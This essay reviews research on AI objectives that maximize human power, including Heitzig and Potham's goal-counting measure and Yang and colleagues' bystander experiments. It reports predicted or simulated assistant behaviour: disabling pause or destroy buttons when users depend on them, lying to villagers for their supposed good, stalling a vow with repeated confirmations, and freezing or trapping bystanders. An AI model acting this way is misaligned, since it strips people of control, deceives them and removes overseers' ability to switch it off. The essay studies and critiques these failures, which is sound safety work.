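An assistant trained to maximize the old man's influence, measured in bits, might give him a board of switches that affect nothing he cares about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, instead measures his power by the goals he could reach. A goal is any state of the world he might want, such as living on the coast or having his nephew to dinner. For each possible goal, the assistant estimates his chance of reaching it if he tried, given the mistakes he tends to make and what everyone else, including the assistant, is likely to do. It does not guess which of these goals he actually has.

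### Counting goals

Let C be the chance of reaching one goal, with a small deduction for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

power = log₂ (the sum of C² over all possible goals).

| Goals within reach | Chance of each | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 50% | 2 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 80% | 5.12 | about 2.4 bits |

Without the squares, the first two rows would tie. Squaring makes eight goals with a 50% chance each worth less than four certain ones, so the assistant gains by making the man's plans more dependable. Heitzig and Potham derive this kind of formula from a list of rules. One is that adding a goal he can't reach changes nothing. Their rules allow any exponent above 1, and they recommend 2.

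The formula correctly counts turning the nephew away for good as a loss of power for the man, even if the man no longer wants visits, because it uses his chance of a visit if he tried to arrange one. The guardian who arranges the same pleasant evening whatever the man does still gives him 0 bits of power.

However, unlikely goals add little to the sum. A goal that he has a 20 per cent chance of reaching adds only 0.04. If moving to the coast is such a goal, the assistant could make the move impossible in order to raise his chance of reaching another goal from 80 to 83 per cent. The sum would lose 0.04 and gain 0.049, so by this measure he would have gained power.

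### Why the weakest people count most

An assistant usually affects more than one person, so Heitzig and Potham also need a way to combine people's power. The assistant adds up

2^(−ξ × power)

for everyone and tries to make the total small. The setting ξ controls how much inequality matters. If it is 1, a person with no bits adds 1 to the total, a person with 1 bit adds a half, and a person with 3 bits adds an eighth. Raising someone from 0 bits to 1 therefore lowers the total by a half, while raising someone from 2 bits to 3 lowers it by only an eighth.

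Heitzig and Potham (2025) present an earlier version of the theory in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They set ξ at 1 to protect a person's "last binary choice". If the old man and a neighbour have 1 bit each, each adds ½ to the total that the assistant tries to keep low, so the total is 1. If the assistant takes away the old man's last choice, he alone adds 1. The neighbour still adds something however powerful he becomes, so the total is always above 1 and no gain for the neighbour can make up for the old man's loss.

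Gains by two neighbours can outweigh the old man's loss, though. With three people at 1 bit each, the total is 1.5. If the old man drops to 0 bits and both neighbours rise to 3, the total falls to 1.25, which improves the assistant's score. Protecting one person's last choice against gains by k others requires 2^ξ − 1 ≥ k. With a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. In a large population, ξ = 1 would be too weak to guarantee such a right.

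### What such an assistant would do

The earlier version includes one small experiment. A simulated person stood behind a locked door, and a robot learned to increase his power without knowing where he wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The other predictions come from small models worked out on paper or from the researchers' expectations.

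Heitzig and Potham regard power as essential to wellbeing, so an assistant trained on their measure of human power aims at people's good, as a guardian does. Whether people become its wards depends on how much it controls and whether they can refuse.

The assistant limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long lists. Suppose a man offered two options picks the one he wants 90 per cent of the time. Under the researchers' model of human error, the sum of squares is 1.6 with two options and peaks at 2.5 with eight, although he would then pick the right one only 56 per cent of the time. With twenty options, the sum falls to 2.1. Limiting the menu is ordinary good design if he can ask to see the rest.

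The same formula can favour giving poor choosers fewer options. If a man offered two options picks the one he wants with probability q, his sum is 2q². A single option always gives 1, which is higher whenever q is below about 71 per cent. The assistant would then "empower" him by leaving him no choice, which is wardship unless he can insist on having one. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people and give them better information, which would raise q, but they have not analysed this. Neither would help someone whose judgement cannot improve.

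The assistant sometimes checks an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 per cent. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 89.1 per cent if the assistant obeys at once, 96.4 per cent if it asks for confirmation once, and 95.8 per cent if it asks twice, so it asks once. This is not wardship, because the person knows the assistant is asking and can insist. But Heitzig and Potham also found that an assistant asks more often when it gives more weight to the future, and enough requests for confirmation would amount to obstruction.

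**Commitments.** People can plan better if they know how an assistant will respond, so the assistant has a reason to label its buttons accurately and commit to acting as labeled. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, the assistant loses nothing by committing to what it would have done anyway, and usually gains. Such commitments partly achieve Philip Pettit's remedy for domination, binding the master with rules. However, the assistant chooses the rules, and it may be unable to explain a complicated one in full.

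**Pause and destroy buttons.** In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its switch working because the person's decision tells it something. Here the assistant weighs the man's power to stop it against the help he would lose. A working pause button gives him one extra bit, since he can then have the assistant on or off. Suppose he pauses it with probability p at each step and has d fewer bits of power while it is off. If the assistant is patient and the settings for inequality between people and over time are both 1, it leaves the button working when

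p(2^d − 1) < 1.

If he loses 1 bit, it always leaves the button working. If he loses 3 bits, it disables the button once p exceeds about 14 per cent. If he loses 10 bits, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. The paper gives a limit of about 9 per cent for 10 bits, but its calculation uses the number of bits where its definitions call for 2 raised to that number.

The assistant usually disables a button that would destroy it, because pressing the button would end its help permanently. More worryingly, the more someone depends on the assistant, the more reason it has to stop him from pausing it. The old man can no longer pay a bill without his assistant, so he is the kind of person whose pause button would stop working. That would be wardship, since he could no longer refuse the assistant's help.

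As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest that developers could make the assistant assume it will eventually break down or even turn against people. Power that depends on the assistant would then count for less, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. The researchers present this assumption as optional, but an assistant that runs someone's life would need it.

**Means of self-harm.** Heitzig and Potham expect, but do not prove, that the assistant would give a person the means to hurt himself only if it thought he would most probably not do so. It would weigh the options he gains now against those he might lose later. If the assistant refuses openly and he can get the means elsewhere, this is ordinary paternalism. But if it controls his shopping and his money, its forecast of his behaviour determines whether he can get them at all.

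**False beliefs.** They also expect the assistant to mislead people about one another in some situations. Suppose a village will keep its bus only if enough people use it, but everyone expects the others to drive. The assistant could save the bus by telling each villager that the others have decided to take it. All of them could then go to more places. But this is plainly wardship, because the assistant would be controlling their beliefs for their own good, and they can't refuse a lie they haven't noticed.

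The researchers list these effects themselves and call for independent experts to attack the whole approach. They would have the assistant favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest, in case their measure leaves out something important. They also propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts. This would discourage lying, but a lie could still score higher than the truth if it raised human power enough to outweigh the penalty.

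Their more general defence is that the AI would mislead people or refuse to be switched off only when this increases total human power, so the behaviour may not be undesirable. This assumes that the measure is right, which is the point in dispute. The villagers, for example, could object to being lied to even if they got their bus.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The old man's nephew is a bystander rather than a ward, because the assistant does not aim at his good. He loses something when the assistant serves somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied such losses in small simulated grids. A user and a bystander walked to goals that moved whenever they reached them, while boxes blocked parts of the grid. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, in the information-theoretic sense, and others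 to help the user reach his goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been alongside an assistant that acted at random.

They tested 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The bystander lost empowerment in this share of them:

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
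| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants trained on the user's goal treated the bystander as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed he would move at random, so freezing him brought less benefit.

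The rates are hard to interpret near 50 per cent. The paper counts any drop, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50 per cent. The program that generated the layouts hemmed the user in with boxes and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's route, which gave the bystander more to lose. Neither point explains away the 96 per cent rate. The simulated bystanders also never adapted to the assistant, though real people might.

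Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment on 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user significantly less successful at reaching his goals.

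A plain sum lets one person's gain cancel out another's equal loss, even if the person who loses had less to begin with. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to a trapped bystander, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. Both approaches require the assistant to know who is affected and what each person can do. The old man's assistant might know this about his nephew, but it would know much less about someone else who wanted the appointment it booked.

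### What people do with power

People often use their power to deliberately give up some of their options, or to risk losing them, as when a monk takes a vow, a couple has a child, or a climber risks her life on a mountain.

The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues for ignoring such choices when training an AI. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with health, money, knowledge and influence, so an AI can help people by increasing these without learning what they ultimately want. The essay also argues that people's particular values are likely to change, and that locking in a mistaken version of them could be disastrous. This is a good argument for building up resources for an unknown future, but it gives less guidance on when to stop. The essay says that the AI would do what the person would want if they were "selfish or sufficiently long-termist", which often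 does not describe new parents.

It also describes Franzmeyer and colleagues' short-sighted helper, which blocked the corridor to the apple. The essay says the helper was trying to stop the other agent from making a poor choice. A guardian reasons the same way, but to protect happiness rather than power. Making the helper look further ahead fixed the problem, because the other agent would come out again. That would not help the monk, who intends to stay inside.

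Heitzig and Potham's measure does better here because it counts becoming a monk among people's possible goals. An assistant that never let anyone join a monastery would lower people's power, so it should eventually obey. But its score also covers every later moment. Suppose the man has 3 bits of power before his vow and 1 bit after it. With ξ at 1, he lowers the assistant's score by 0.125 a year before the vow and 0.5 a year after it, so each year of delay improves the score by 0.375, before any discount for time. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep the monastery open to him but delay his vow by repeatedly asking whether he is sure.

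Other people want to hand decisions over. A man who lets his assistant choose his dinner loses no power by this measure if he could have any dinner he asked for, so the assistant has no reason to make him cook. That seems right. But the measure also counts everything he can do only through the assistant, so he could become completely dependent without losing any power. If developers correct this by making the assistant assume it will break down, it gains a reason to teach him to cook even if he doesn't want to learn. The formula cannot determine how much independence he wants, so somebody has to ask him.

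Counting goals also ignores how much each one is worth. Sen found the same fault in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking of menus. If the list includes forty goals about tea and one about a nephew, the tea goals dominate the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. One of their alternatives treats every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a list but increases the number of trivial differences that count.

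They also suggest letting the assistant learn which goals a person actually has and give those more weight. It would then partly maximize the person's power and partly play an assistance game. This would solve the tea problem but bring back the problem of shrinking wants. If the old man stopped asking about his nephew, the assistant would gradually give visits less weight.

### Who decides whether people are free?

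Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI systems should increasingly evaluate how actions affect human agency. People's sense of control is unreliable, since experiments can make them feel responsible for things they did not cause. A powerful AI might therefore take control away from people while they still feel in control. People would also struggle to foresee how a complicated plan would affect their later freedom.

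In one simulation, a person repeatedly chose among four options with the same average reward, and his liking for each drifted at random. Without an AI, he kept using all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it expected him to value most and slightly increased his liking for it. The nudge was 1/200 the size of the random drift, but over 10,000 choices he came to favour a single option. A hard limit on how far the AI could change an option's value preserved more of his choices. Because the researchers built the feedback into the model, the simulation shows that small nudges can add up, but not that they do so in real life.

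Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring an AI both on what a person intends and on a separate measure of agency, with a penalty when any of the person's goals loses value. As written, the penalty multiplies whatever value the goal has left. Suppose the nephew's visits are worth 8 and the penalty factor is a half. If the assistant makes the visits harder to arrange and their value falls to 4, they count as 2. If it ends the visits, they count as 0 with or without the penalty, so the penalty has no effect in the case that matters most.

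A better formula would still leave an AI judging how free people are. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote wellbeing, so something has to decide which ones do. They say that a truly safe AI might serve people better by choosing their goals for them than by following their intentions. An evaluator that could dismiss the old man's feeling of freedom as an illusion could also dismiss his feeling of being trapped.

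Those two judgements should not have equal standing. An AI that notices a contented man losing control of his affairs can usefully tell him, or someone he trusts. If he complains that he is trapped, it should not be able to overrule him because of a high score. As a partial safeguard, Mitelut and colleagues propose checking an AI's actions against public standards that people can read and argue about, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers accept that working out how every action affects everyone's agency is intractable, and that whether AI may take over most human agency is a political question.

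### Power as a limit

Developers could also use human power as a constraint. The assistant would follow a person's requests, or pursue some other aim, but only in ways that did not reduce human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* sketches one version, in which the assistant may act only if the expected future is at least as good as keeping total power at its present level forever. London and Heidari's minimum conditions for helping someone are also constraints of this kind.

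An assistant under such a limit has no reason to push people into becoming more capable than they want to be. It also can't make up for a loss of freedom with a gain in comfort. But a limit on total power would allow it to weaken one person while strengthening others, so each person would need a separate limit. If developers took the old man's current power as the starting point, the limit would preserve only the little he has left. And a strict limit would stop the assistant from helping with a vow, a gift or a dangerous climb.

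One solution is to exempt losses that a person knowingly asks for. But someone then has to judge whether he knows what he is asking for, and an assistant that judged this too strictly could use the exemption to manage him. It would be safer for the assistant to explain the consequences, check once more that he wants to go ahead if the step is irreversible, and then do as he says.

The table applies the four objectives and this limit, with its exemption, to five cases. Nobody has run these tests, so the entries are predictions based on how each objective works.

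| Case | Momentary satisfaction | Long-term wellbeing | Empowerment | Goal-based power | Power as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man wants to climb a dangerous mountain | Books the trip | Discourages him if it predicts injury or regret | Stalls, since death would end his influence | Books the trip if he will very probably survive | Explains the danger, then books the trip |
| A woman wants to give away her savings | Sends the money at once | Sends it if she will probably be glad later | Delays, since money keeps options open | Asks her to confirm, perhaps several times, then sends it | Asks once more, then sends it |
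| A student wants the answer and no lesson | Gives the answer | Teaches if the later benefit outweighs the annoyance | Teaches if the skill would give the student more influence | Gives the answer, unless it has to assume it may break down | Gives the answer and offers the lesson |
| A gambler wants a year-long block that she cannot lift | Sets the block, then lifts it when she protests | Keeps the block if it predicts she will be better off | Resists, unless the money saved gives her more influence | Sets the block if it protects more goals than it closes off | Sets the block on her terms |
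| A user wants the village hall every evening, and so do the neighbours | Books every evening | Books every evening, unless a quarrel would hurt the user | Books every evening | Shares the hall, if it counts the neighbours | Leaves the neighbours enough evenings to keep their options |
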